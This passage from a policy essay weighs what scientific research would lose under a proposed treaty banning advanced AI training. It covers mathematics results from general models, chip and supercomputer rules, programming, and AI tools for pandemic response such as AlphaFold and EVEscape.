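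Biologists might have invented the AI methods they needed even under a ban. Many of the innovations in Barnett's study needed very little computation, and the draft encourages research on applications. But anyone who invented something like attention for proteins would soon have noticed that it also worked for text. The research office would then have had to restrict it, and sharing it with other biologists could have become illegal.

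The technical body could add new methods to the list, subject to the same American and Chinese vetoes, but the best methods would be the hardest to add. A technique that made protein models ten times cheaper to train, using the same fill-in-the-gap training as language models, might well make language models cheaper too. The office could safely approve techniques that relied on features specific to proteins or the atmosphere, and there are surely many of those left to find. Discoveries in narrow fields can also improve general AI. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) mentions a system that found faster ways to multiply matrices. Multiplying matrices is most of what AI chips do during training, so the discovery helps to speed up AI itself.

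Supporters of a ban can reply, with some justification, that science has hardly begun to use the methods it already has. A freeze would do little damage in its first few years. But the backlog of unused methods may be small. AlphaFold 2 used attention about three years after the transformer paper, and AlphaFold 3 adopted diffusion about four years after it became popular for image generation. If good general methods reach leading scientific models that quickly, a freeze would start to deprive scientists of useful new ones within a decade. Over a century, a frozen list of methods could hold science back much more than the compute cap.

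### What studies of AI in research have found

The largest studies of AI in science mostly cover the years before general models became useful for research. Hao and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and checked its answers against experts' labels. They found about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75 percent of the total, though the share has risen steeply. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would hardly affect two of the most common methods: support vector machines, an older technique for sorting data into classes, and convolutional networks, which are often used on images.

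Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Early-career scientists who used AI led their first project 1.37 years earlier. Some of the gap is surely selection, since ambitious or well-funded scientists may take up AI sooner. It persisted when the team compared scientists with similar early careers, but no such comparison can remove every difference between them.

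The benefit to science as a whole was less clear. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar topics lie close together, and measured how widely a sample of papers was spread. Papers that used AI were spread 4.63 percent less widely than the others, and the narrowing appeared in more than 70 percent of over 200 subfields. AI use was also associated with 22 percent less engagement among scientists with one another's work. The availability of data seemed to explain the pattern better than funding or a topic's popularity did, as researchers moved toward topics with plenty of data for a model to learn from.

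*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) examines a broader set of more than 227 million works from 1960 to 2024 in 46 fields. It separates papers that used AI as a method from papers that only discussed it. Use of AI grew exponentially after 2015 but stayed concentrated in a few topics close to computer science and conventional statistics. Papers that used AI attracted more citations than Castro-Torres and colleagues thought they deserved. Journals also retracted them at higher rates, except in some fields of physical science and engineering, including computer science.

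The threefold difference in papers does not measure how much science a ban would destroy. If AI users win citations partly at other scientists' expense, their personal gains overstate the gain to everyone. A ban might even push a few researchers back towards neglected problems with little data, although a 4.63 percent narrowing is too small to be strong evidence for this. Both studies suggest that AI had sped up parts of science by about 2024 without transforming most of it, and that many of the tools responsible would survive a ban.

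### What general models now do for research

The strongest evidence that general models have changed this comes from mathematics. In August 2026, an early version of OpenAI's Astra model produced ten new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The model's output would have cost customers roughly $2,000 in total, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People then wrote up the arguments with the model's help, and the model translated each proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

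On 28 August, OpenAI began training a newer internal model. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* records that by 21 September the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other long-standing problems. On 6 October, the company released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

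OpenAI withdrew only three of the 722 manuscripts, a day after releasing them. A sign error invalidated the argument in one, and the other two depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Mathematicians who advise the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, *OpenAI maths release*, 2026). Other mathematicians still have to absorb the results and find uses for them.

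Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have reported advances in mathematics, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests that such work could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. That may take a while, because a proof about the equations of fluid flow does not by itself improve a weather forecast. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI, because a computer can check a finished proof without lab experiments or clinical trials. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of what AI can do in biology than of what it can do in fields such as software.

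Researchers in other fields also use general models for a lot of routine work. Epoch AI used one general model to sift about 34,000 candidate papers for its biology catalogue and another to extract the details. Castro-Torres and colleagues ran a seven-billion-parameter language model on 96 A100 chips for about 92 hours to read their abstracts. Together, those chips are as fast as about 30 H100s, so the draft would require them to be at a monitored site. The work would remain legal because the draft allows people to run existing models.

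That permission also reduces the loss to mathematics. If a ban began now, mathematicians could in principle keep using a model as good as OpenAI's for decades, at three hours of computation per result. They might also learn to use it better. With only a prompt telling it not to give up, the publicly available model GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem about networks that had been open for half a century, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*. The draft's definition of controlled training methods doesn't include prompting, though its research ban would cover better algorithms for running models.

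A ban would deprive mathematicians of the next model. A frozen model would probably still fail at most of the roughly 3,600 problems it could not solve, and it would gradually have fewer solvable problems left to work on. Access could also narrow, because the models that are best at mathematics are likely to be among the first that can automate AI research and so trigger controls on inference. Mathematicians would then need an inspector's permission to use the models they most wanted. An exception for mathematics could not solve this, because much of the theory behind AI is mathematics.

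### Could narrow tools supply most of the benefit?

The best-known case for doing without the most powerful systems comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. In *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2024), he proposes hard limits on the computation used to train and run a model. He believes humanity could still have "nearly all of the benefits we really want from AI".

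His argument starts from the success of narrow systems. If people can specify a task precisely, for example with a computable score, they can probably train a machine to do it better than people can. Go, image recognition and protein structure prediction all fit this description. He adds that many of the extra benefits superhuman general AI might bring would come from technologies with large risks of their own. On this view, people would give up rather little by stopping, and would avoid building systems they probably could not control.

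Aguirre would let scientists use general models as well as narrow tools, provided people can understand and control them. He sets his limit somewhat beyond the frontier of early 2024. He estimates that training GPT-4 took around 10^25 FLOP, which is ten times MIRI's cap. Researchers would therefore keep chatbots and coding assistants under his proposal, and MIRI's draft would also let them keep existing ones.

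The reply is that the most useful research tools have since become general. In 2024, Aguirre wrote that no model could reliably carry out careful formal reasoning through many steps by itself. Two years later, general models were doing so on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. One solved an 80-year-old problem posed by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that, according to OpenAI, the model was neither trained specifically for mathematics nor built to search for proofs.

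This does not refute Aguirre, because a narrow theorem-prover might have found many of the same proofs if companies had spent as much on it. Mathematics is the field where his method ought to work best, since a proof checker provides the kind of score he has in mind. Companies had commercial reasons to build one general model instead, since they can sell it to programmers and lawyers as well as mathematicians. Weather and protein structure also strongly support his view, as specialised models do excellent work there with a tiny fraction of the computation that general models use.

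His recipe is less useful where nobody can specify the score in advance. A biologist, for example, has to decide which hypothesis deserves a year of work, notice that an odd result matters, or connect two literatures that few people read together. A general model can attempt all of these, and also write the code, run AlphaFold and interpret its output. How much this adds to laboratory science is still uncertain, because the published successes are concentrated in mathematics and the bibliometric studies mostly predate the best models. "Nearly all" was a reasonable guess in early 2024 but now looks too optimistic, at least for mathematics.

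The tools that science could keep under a ban also depend on when it begins. A ban in 2024 would have left mathematicians with GPT-4, whereas one at the end of 2026 could leave them with models that solve famous open problems. Each further year of development would add more tools, as long as none of them made controls on inference necessary.

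## What would stop in chips, supercomputers and software

A frozen model still needs a computer to run on, and AI chips usually last only a few years in service. Scientists who kept all their models under a ban would therefore still depend on its hardware rules. MIRI's draft treaty provides for counting and inspecting chips, and it also restricts how people may improve them, how many factories may make, and how fast they may run.

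### The clauses on chips

The draft restricts research on advances in fabricating "AI-relevant" chips or their components, and on designing faster or more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues argue that inspectors can track AI chips only because very few factories can make them, so a new way to manufacture them elsewhere would undermine the whole system. They add that more efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, which would make a data centre easier to hide. The limits might later extend to consumer hardware if ordinary computers became good at training AI.

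Chip factories could stay open, but any that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Inspectors would follow each AI chip from fabrication to installation. Member countries could normally sell AI chips to each other. Selling the machines that make the chips would need the consent of both the United States and China, because a factory can add to a country's computing power for much longer than a shipment of chips can. The two governments could also cap yearly production at a level that replaced old chips and allowed "modest expansion" for approved uses.

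To stop secret training, the treaty's technical body could limit how quickly data moves between chips, how fast each chip calculates or reads its memory, and how precise its arithmetic is. With the methods of 2025, training a model needs much more bandwidth between chips than running a trained one does. A data centre with slow connections between its chips could therefore still run a model to answer users' questions but could not train a large one.

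Scher and colleagues expect monitoring production to have "relatively small spillover effects". Some production lines make both AI chips and phone chips, but inspectors can easily tell the finished products apart. Today's AI chips have special circuits for multiplying matrices and a lot of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory stacked in layers and packaged beside the processor. Other advanced chips could move freely between member countries.

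Scher and colleagues say there is no clear line between AI chips and other chips, so their monitoring rule counts a cluster's total speed. This approach works well for monitoring but less well for research. A better way to make transistors improves both phones and AI chips, and while the method is still in the laboratory, there is no finished chip to inspect.

Both phone makers and AI companies want chips made with A14, the next major manufacturing process from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. According to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), these chips will run 10 to 15 percent faster than those made with N2, the company's newest process, or use 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed. It takes five to seven years to develop such a process, build the capacity and reach high output. TSMC plans volume production of A14 in 2028, so a ban that began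 in 2027 might come too late to affect it much but could stop its successor.

The treaty's research office could classify that successor as "controlled" research and let TSMC develop it under supervision for phones only. This would spare phone makers most of the harm. But phones and laptops would then keep getting better at running AI, and perhaps at training it, so the office would have a reason to refuse.

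### One industry for AI and everything else

AI companies now pay for much of the industry's growth. In the second quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 66 percent of TSMC's revenue, and smartphones 22 percent. In the third quarter, the shares were 68 and 21 percent, according to the Chinese business report *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026). A year earlier, they were 57 and 30 percent. The high-performance category also includes processors for desktops and laptops, as TweakTown's *TSMC posts $33.1 billion for the quarter* points out, so AI's own share is lower.

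Estimates of AI's share of the most advanced chip production differ widely. Epoch AI calculates that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12 percent of the world's advanced logic output (processors, without memory) in 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts AI at just under 60 percent of the output of TSMC's 3-nanometre process in 2026, rising to 86 percent in 2027, The Decoder reports. The two estimates are compatible because Epoch AI also counted 5-nanometre production and covered an earlier year, when most leading AI chips were not yet made at 3 nanometres.

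The same four designers used over 90 percent of the world's HBM and of its advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor. This supports Scher and colleagues' reply, because inspectors could concentrate on memory and packaging plants, where AI companies are nearly the only customers, and disrupt other chipmaking less. That approach would have worked well in 2025 but will work less well if AI chips also take most of the newest logic production.

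A ban would also affect the money available to build factories. TSMC plans to spend between $60 billion and $64 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, up from $40.9 billion in 2025 (TSMC, 2026). It gives demand for AI as a main reason, and 70 to 80 percent of the money will go to advanced processes. In the second quarter, its investment equalled 39 percent of its revenue. At the same rate, but without income from high-performance computing, it could have spent about $21 billion a year, a third of the 2026 budget.

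That is close to a worst case, since people would still buy laptops and a ban would let chipmakers replace worn-out AI chips. The industry also advanced for decades without AI money. Creative Strategies' *The Reordering To AI/HPC* credits Apple with much of TSMC's rise, and expects Nvidia to overtake Apple as a source of TSMC's revenue only in 2026, with about $33 billion to Apple's $27 billion. Phone makers could presumably pay for new processes again, but more slowly. TSMC expects to start using ASML's next generation of expensive lithography machines in 2030, but that might happen later if a smaller market gave it less reason to buy them.

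For the first few years, though, a ban could make ordinary computing cheaper. The high-bandwidth memory used in AI chips takes about three times as much factory capacity as standard memory, and memory prices have risen enough to weaken demand for phones. Chipmakers are already moving capacity from phones to AI. SemiAnalysis estimates that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers now meant for smartphones could make about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin processors. If governments capped AI chips, some of that capacity would go back to phones and laptops. Laboratories might also be able to rent chips that AI companies had bought for training.

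Over decades, the cap on production would matter more than this temporary glut. Koopman and Frazier, in *The problem with pausing data centers*, object that limiting computing "rations progress through politics" and lets whoever issues the permits do the rationing. They were attacking an American bill to pause data-centre construction, but the objection applies more strongly to the treaty, under which two governments could set the world's yearly supply. A biologist would need both Washington and Beijing to count her work among the "approved applications". Scher and colleagues considered ending AI chip production completely, but rejected the idea because the chips bring large benefits.

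### What would happen to supercomputers

The 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters would apply to every supercomputer. To compare different machines, the draft multiplies the number of operations a second by the number of bits in each. On this measure, sixteen H100s are equivalent to about 4 petaflops (4 × 10^15 operations a second) in the 64-bit arithmetic that most physical simulations use. LineShine, a Chinese machine at the top of the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers, reached 2,198 petaflops (TOP500, 2026), about 555 times the limit. The rule would cover LineShine because of its speed, even though its owners might say that its custom 304-core processors are not AI chips.

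Such a machine could keep running under monitoring, but its operators would have to update an inventory of chips every 90 days, give two weeks' notice before moving any, and count broken chips as working until inspectors certified their destruction. Military and intelligence agencies could negotiate less intrusive checks. A weather office or a physics laboratory would face paperwork and some delay but could continue most of its work.

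The research limits would do more harm, because supercomputers increasingly use the same kind of chips as AI. In June 2026, 276 of the 500 machines on the TOP500 list had accelerators, which are chips (mostly GPUs) that take over the heaviest arithmetic from the main processors. Six months earlier, 255 machines had them (TOP500, *Highlights*, 2026), and those machines supplied 86.2 percent of the list's total computing power (The Next Platform, 2025). Some systems no longer have two separate kinds of chip to regulate. JUPITER and Alps, two of the ten fastest, use an NVIDIA module in which a GPU and a conventional processor share memory. The draft asks countries to avoid, where possible, keeping AI chips and other chips at the same site, but Scher and colleagues accept that this is not strictly necessary.

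Limits on how chips run could also slow simulations. A climate model divides the atmosphere into blocks and spreads them over many chips, which must exchange results with their neighbours at every step, so slow cables would delay it as well as AI training. Many simulations also spend more time waiting for data from memory than calculating. On a second TOP500 test that imitates such work, LineShine reaches 22 petaflops, about one percent of its headline speed. A cap on memory bandwidth would slow these programs directly, while a cap on arithmetic speed might hardly affect them. Inspectors who wanted to spare science should therefore cap arithmetic speed where they can.

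Some scientists would be glad if AI had less influence on chip design. AI models work well with numbers of 16, 8 or even 4 bits, so chip designers have given increasing space to low-precision circuits. Simulations often need 64 bits because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. An H100 can perform up to 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, but Nvidia's B300, a later chip built for AI, can perform little more than one trillion. Programmers can combine many low-precision operations into one precise result, but this takes extra work and does not suit every program.

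A ban might therefore push designers back towards scientific needs. A chip with fast 64-bit and slow 16-bit arithmetic would be good for simulations and poor for training AI, so inspectors should have little objection to it. Governments have paid for chips designed for science before. Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, still among the ten fastest, uses its own processor, and IT-Online notes that no single technology dominates the top ten. But such chips sell in small numbers, and scientists have benefited greatly from hardware that AI companies and video gamers paid to develop. Scientific computing would probably still lose from a long freeze, though less than AI would.

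### How much progress comes from faster computers

Estimating the losses from a freeze requires knowing how much additional computing power improves results. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses decades of records on weather forecasting, oil exploration, protein folding, chess and Go to measure how performance in each field changed as computing power grew. In most of these fields, each tenfold increase in computing power brought roughly the same improvement.

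| Field | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Error falls by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy score | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | Success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |
| Chess | 242 Elo rating points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo rating points | 49% | 104 |

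Each equal step forward takes ten times as much computing as the last. In weather forecasting, this is partly because halving the width, length and height of each block of atmosphere gives eight times as many blocks to calculate. The average error in American three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, but the forecasters' computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017.

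Two things that both rise over time tend to correlate even if neither causes the other, so Thompson and colleagues use engineers' own experiments to show that computing was a cause of the improvement. For example, forecasters can let a one-hour calculation run for two hours to see whether a computer twice as fast would give a better forecast. These experiments are good evidence that computing helps, but they do not show that hardware alone produced 94 percent of the improvement. Programmers also had to write better methods to make use of each new machine, and the percentages include some of their contribution.

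The results are less reliable for some fields than for others. About 200 papers on protein folding gave only five usable figures for computing power, and two of those were for versions of AlphaFold, which also used much better methods. For oil, Thompson and colleagues planned to study four companies but had good enough data for only one. They also adjusted BP's results because oil gets harder to find as companies use up the easy sites.

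Better software can sometimes replace hardware. One test cited in the study found that a modern chess program running on a single 1994 computer could have matched world champion Garry Kasparov, whereas IBM needed a supercomputer to beat him. Under a ban on better chips, researchers could still improve chess programs and climate simulations, as long as the new methods did not also advance general AI.

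### Twenty years with and without better chips

Suppose the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles every three years. After 20 years, a laboratory with a constant budget would have 2^(20/3), or about 100 times, as much computing. At 0.33°F for each tenfold increase, its three-day forecasts should improve by about 0.66°F. If governments completely froze chip technology, the laboratory would gain nothing from hardware.

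Real cases would probably fall in between. TSMC began mass production on its N2 process in late 2025 and plans to start on A14 in 2028, roughly three years later. A 25 to 30 percent cut in power allows 1.33 to 1.43 times as many operations for the same electricity. If electricity use is a rough guide to cost, better manufacturing alone falls well short of doubling operations per dollar every three years, and the rest of the gain must come from better chip design. A research office that allowed new manufacturing processes but no new AI chip designs would therefore preserve some of the gain.

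| What happens for 20 years | Growth in computing | Gain in three-day forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar doubles every three years | about 100-fold | 0.66°F |
| Only manufacturing improves | 7- to 11-fold | 0.27 to 0.34°F |
| Chips are frozen, but the budget grows 3% a year | 1.8-fold | 0.08°F |
| Chips and budget are both frozen | none | 0 |

Buying more machines is a poor substitute for better chips. To match a hundredfold improvement, the laboratory would need a hundred times as many machines and the electricity to run them, and it would have to get those machines from a supply capped by the treaty.

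Two-thirds of a degree is more than a fifth of the forecast error that remained in 2017. In other fields, the same calculation soon gives impossible answers. AlphaFold 2 scored 92 out of 100 in the protein test, so no amount of computing could add another 13 points. Even in forecasting, a century of doubling would cut errors by 3.3°F, which is more than the whole error in 2017. Extending these trends can't show how much progress a centuries-long ban would prevent, because most fields would run into other limits first.

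The comparison also depends on how fast chips would have improved without a ban. Thompson and colleagues warn that the long decline in the cost of computing is already slowing as chips approach physical limits. If the doubling time rose to six years even without a ban, 20 years would bring only a tenfold gain, and the loss from a complete freeze would be half as large. The ban would still be harmful, but some of the stagnation blamed on it would have happened anyway.

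### What programmers would lose

Under a ban, programmers could keep any model that governments still let them run, so their loss would depend on how much today's models help and how much better ones would have helped. In an early study in the first half of 2025, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks on software they knew well and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. They took 19 percent longer with AI, though they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. This result applied to experts working on familiar code, and less experienced programmers may well have gained more.

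Models have improved so much since then that the trial is a poor guide to late 2026, when OpenAI's agents could finish many research tasks unaided. But a company's output does not rise in proportion to the number of tasks AI can finish. If a programmer spends a third of her week writing code and AI doubles her speed at that, she finishes a week's work in five-sixths of a week, which raises her output by 20 percent. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, her output would rise by only 50 percent, unless AI also sped up design, testing and meetings.

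The draft lets developers train old models a little further, so they could update a model frozen in 2026 to cover programming tools invented in 2035. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the limit allows about 170 billion tokens of new code and manuals, and developers could use the first 17 billion without asking for approval. An old model could keep up with new programming languages fairly well, even if its reasoning never improved much. The main loss would be the missed improvement in models, which might be large if the next few generations could have run whole software projects.

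Controls on inference would do much more damage, because programmers would lose help they already had and companies might be left with a lot of AI-written code that few of their staff fully understood. An approved model with fixed limits might be enough for routine programming, but regulators would have reason to restrict the best programming models first, as they would the best mathematical ones.

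Security is the part of software that a freeze might help. Both defenders and attackers can use AI to find flaws. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Scher and colleagues think that defenders may eventually be able to protect all critical computer systems, but that AI capable of attacking them will probably arrive first. If models stopped improving, defenders could use the existing ones to find and repair most of the flaws those models can detect, without a stronger model exposing new flaws to attackers every few months.

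That advantage depends on defenders being free to use the models. If a hospital's software supplier needed an inspector's permission to scan its own code, it might wait weeks for an answer, while a criminal with a downloaded model could start at once.

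## Medicine and pandemic preparedness

Waiting weeks for permission to run a model would do more harm during an epidemic than at most software companies. Opponents of a ban often cite vaccines as an example of what the world would lose, as Kaplan did with his universal vaccine, but AI helps much more with some steps of the response to a new virus than with others.

The Bundibugyo outbreak of 2026 is a good test case. On 17 May, the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency over Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the better-known Zaire species of Ebola, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda. By 30 November, the DRC had confirmed more than 12,100 cases and nearly 6,000 deaths, according to *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026), from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI). CEPI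 funds vaccines against such threats and wants the world to be able to produce a safe and effective one within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat.

A ban could stop developers from training better general models or better narrow ones, or stop scientists from using existing models. MIRI's draft treaty would mainly stop developers from training better general models.

### Detecting a virus and forecasting its spread

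CEPI's director of strategy, Mark Lucera, points out in *From pandemic to preparedness* (2026) that the 100 days begin only after someone has detected a threat and identified it. In the Bundibugyo outbreak, the test that front-line clinics used most, GeneXpert, could detect Zaire but not Bundibugyo. *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026), an update from the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, reports that this substantially delayed the confirmation and isolation of cases. A better algorithm would not have helped these clinics, because their test was for a different virus.

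Software that uses machine learning can search news reports and health records for signs of outbreaks, but it may save little time. BlueDot, a Canadian company that scans news with such software, warned its clients about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan at the end of December 2019. ProMED, an email list run by human experts, sent a warning at almost the same time.

A laboratory can read a virus's genome within days of getting a sample. Ordinary software, with little or no machine learning, then compares the genome with those of known viruses to find its relatives. Portable sequencing machines do use small neural networks to turn electrical signals into genetic letters, but a cap on training compute would not affect networks of that size. Machine learning could add more by predicting how an unfamiliar virus will behave. *Unveiling the ghost*, a 2025 review of machine learning in virology,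 found that research has concentrated on SARS-CoV-2 and influenza A because most other viruses lack enough training data.

To forecast an epidemic, researchers traditionally divide the population into groups, such as susceptible, infected and recovered, and calculate how quickly people move between them. Cramer, Ray and colleagues compared 27 models of American COVID-19 deaths in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (2022). Combining the models' forecasts gave more reliable results than any single model, but errors 20 weeks ahead were three to five times as large as errors one week ahead.

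General models may be improving these forecasts. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), Aygün and colleagues at Google had a language model write forecasting programs, test them and revise them. Fourteen of the programs predicted COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The test used past data, and forecasting a new disease is harder.

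### How AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape

A virus's genome gives the order of the amino acids in each of its proteins, but antibodies recognise a protein's folded shape. Biologists used to determine these shapes almost entirely by experiment. They had to produce enough of a protein, purify it, prepare a sample and collect good data, and any of these steps could fail. After decades of this work, only 35 percent of human proteins had an entry in the main public archive, according to *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*. Many of those entries covered only a fragment of the protein.

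Researchers also tried to calculate shapes from physics, but simulating even a moderately large protein took too much computation. By about 2010 they had turned to evolution for clues, as *Starting at Go* recounts. Two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, even if they are far apart in the chain. For example, if a mutation replaces a small amino acid with a bulky one, the protein may keep its shape only if a neighbour becomes smaller. Biologists can look for these paired changes by comparing the same protein in thousands of species, and so estimate which parts of the chain touch.

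AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind entered in a 2020 contest, learned to use this evidence much better than earlier programs. It works in four steps, the last three of which *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* describes:

1. Software searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences.
2. A network called the Evoformer uses attention to look for patterns in the aligned sequences and to estimate how each pair of amino acids is arranged in space.
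3. A second network, the structure module, moves and rotates the amino acids into a three-dimensional model.
4. AlphaFold feeds the result back in as a new input and repeats the process three times to refine it.

It also gives a confidence score for each part of the structure, so biologists know which parts to check in the laboratory.

The contest, CASP, is a blind test. Organisers give each team the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published. They score each prediction out of 100 by how much of the protein lies close to its true position. AlphaFold 2 averaged 88 across 96 targets, according to *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*, and its median score was 92. Its typical error in placing a protein's backbone was about 1.5 ångströms, roughly the length of a carbon-carbon bond. In the contest's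 overall ranking, AlphaFold 2 scored 244 and the runner-up scored 92. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021), written by members of the assessment team, says that AlphaFold 2's models were often essentially indistinguishable from experimental structures.

For many proteins, AlphaFold has replaced months of laboratory work with a few hours of computing, but it would have saved much less time on the SARS-CoV-2 spike protein in early 2020. Researchers using an electron microscope published the structure of the spike, which most COVID-19 vaccines copy, less than six weeks after the virus's genome came out. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled on their vaccine's sequence even earlier, on 13 January, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. They could move quickly because researchers had spent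 years studying related coronaviruses and already knew how to hold a spike protein in the right shape.

AlphaFold should help more with a virus from a poorly studied family, although its predictions are usually less accurate when it has few related sequences to compare. Researchers also cannot determine from a protein's shape whether antibodies against it will protect anyone.

### How EVEscape predicts immune escape

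A virus can mutate so that antibodies from an earlier infection or vaccination no longer bind to it well. Virologists look for these escape mutations by making thousands of variants of a viral protein and measuring which ones antibodies bind to poorly. These laboratory scans need antibodies from people who have been infected or vaccinated, so they can't start until an epidemic is well under way.

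Thadani, Gurev and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape*, present a method called EVEscape that does not need those antibodies. It scores each mutation by multiplying three probabilities:

P(escape) = P(the virus still works) × P(antibodies can reach the site) × P(the change disrupts binding)

The first factor, fitness, comes from a neural network trained on related proteins from many viruses. The network learns which combinations of amino acids have survived evolution, so it can estimate whether a mutated protein would still work. The same mutation may be harmless to one strain of a virus and fatal to another, and the network can account for this. For the second factor, EVEscape calculates how far each site sticks out from the protein and how flexible it is. The third factor depends on how much the mutation changes the site's electric charge and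 how strongly it repels water, both of which affect how proteins bind.

The escape score is the product of three factors, so a very low score on any one of them makes the total low. A mutation that scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 has an escape score of 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.5. Another mutation might disrupt binding almost completely, at 0.95, but damage the protein so badly that its fitness is only 0.1. With the same accessibility, its escape score would be less than 0.09.

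To test the method, Thadani and colleagues trained it only on coronavirus sequences from before January 2020. They then took the top tenth of its predictions for the part of the spike that attaches to human cells and counted how many had appeared more than 100 times in a global database of virus sequences by May 2023.

| Method | What it needed | Top predictions later seen |
|---|---|---|
| EVEscape | Sequences from before the pandemic | 50% |
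| Laboratory scans, 17 months into the pandemic | 36 antibodies and 55 blood samples | 46% |
| Laboratory scans, 10 months into the pandemic | 10 antibodies | 32% |
| An earlier computer model | No antibodies | 24% |

EVEscape could have matched the best scans about 17 months sooner if it had existed in 2020. One of its highest-scoring sites was position 484 on the spike protein, where mutations later made the antibody drug bamlanivimab ineffective.

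The 50 percent figure overstates how useful the method would have been at the time. In December 2020, when the first vaccines were reaching the public, only 3 percent of the top predictions had appeared. A vaccine designer could not have learned from EVEscape's list which mutations would spread first, or when. The list would have been more useful for choosing antibody drugs that did not depend on vulnerable sites.

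A later paper, *Computationally designed proteins mimic antibody immune evasion in viral evolution*, used a stricter test, counting only mutations found in more than 1,000 viral strains. Of EVEscape's top pre-pandemic predictions, 33 percent passed, compared with 15 percent for early laboratory scans. After the researchers retrained the model on sequences up to July 2022, 85 of its 218 predicted mutations passed, or about 39 percent. Adding more recent laboratory data to the scans left their rate at about 15 percent. Retraining a network this small would almost certainly need far less than 10^22 FLOP, so researchers could still do it under the draft without asking permission.

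### Designed vaccines, antibodies and antibiotics

Researchers also use AI to design the antigen, the part of a vaccine that the immune system learns to recognise. In June 2026, a British team reported the first human trial of a vaccine whose active component came entirely from computer simulations, according to the University of Southampton's *Southampton helps trial new universal vaccine technology* (2026). The team fed machine-learning software all the available genetic sequences for sarbecoviruses, the group that includes SARS and SARS-CoV-2. They then designed an antigen that combined features common to the whole group.

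The trial had 39 healthy volunteers, and reports of its results differ. University Hospital Southampton's *New AI-designed universal vaccine could protect against future virus outbreaks* (2026) emphasises that the vaccine was safe and produced immune responses to SARS, SARS-CoV-2 and related bat viruses. Emirates 24|7's *AI-developed vaccine tested on humans shows limited results* (2026) reports that it did not produce a significant rise in antibodies. Both accounts can be true, because most British adults already had antibodies from COVID-19 vaccines or infections, which would make a further rise harder to detect. Still, a small trial with no clear rise in antibodies is weak evidence that the vaccine would protect people.

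Results in animals were more encouraging. In guinea pigs, the designed antigen produced more antibodies against the original SARS virus than a comparison antigen based on SARS-CoV-2, according to *A computationally designed antigen eliciting broad humoral responses against SARS-CoV-2*. After three doses, though, the comparison antigen did better against SARS-CoV-2. The designed antigen thus gave broader protection but a weaker response to one virus, which might be a good compromise for a vaccine that governments stockpile before they know which virus will emerge. The team plans a larger trial.

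The vaccine's designer, Jonathan Heeney, says in Gavi's *Could AI help us develop vaccines against viruses that don’t yet exist?* that a person might compare hundreds of sequences, whereas AI can explore millions of combinations. His team still makes the best 10 to 20 designs and tests each one in the laboratory. CEPI's *Getting ahead of pandemic threats with better, faster, AI vaccine design* reports that CEPI's partners have also used AI to prepare for bird flu, designing H5N1 antigens that are more stable and more effective than earlier ones, and that scientists could turn these antigens into a new vaccine within days.

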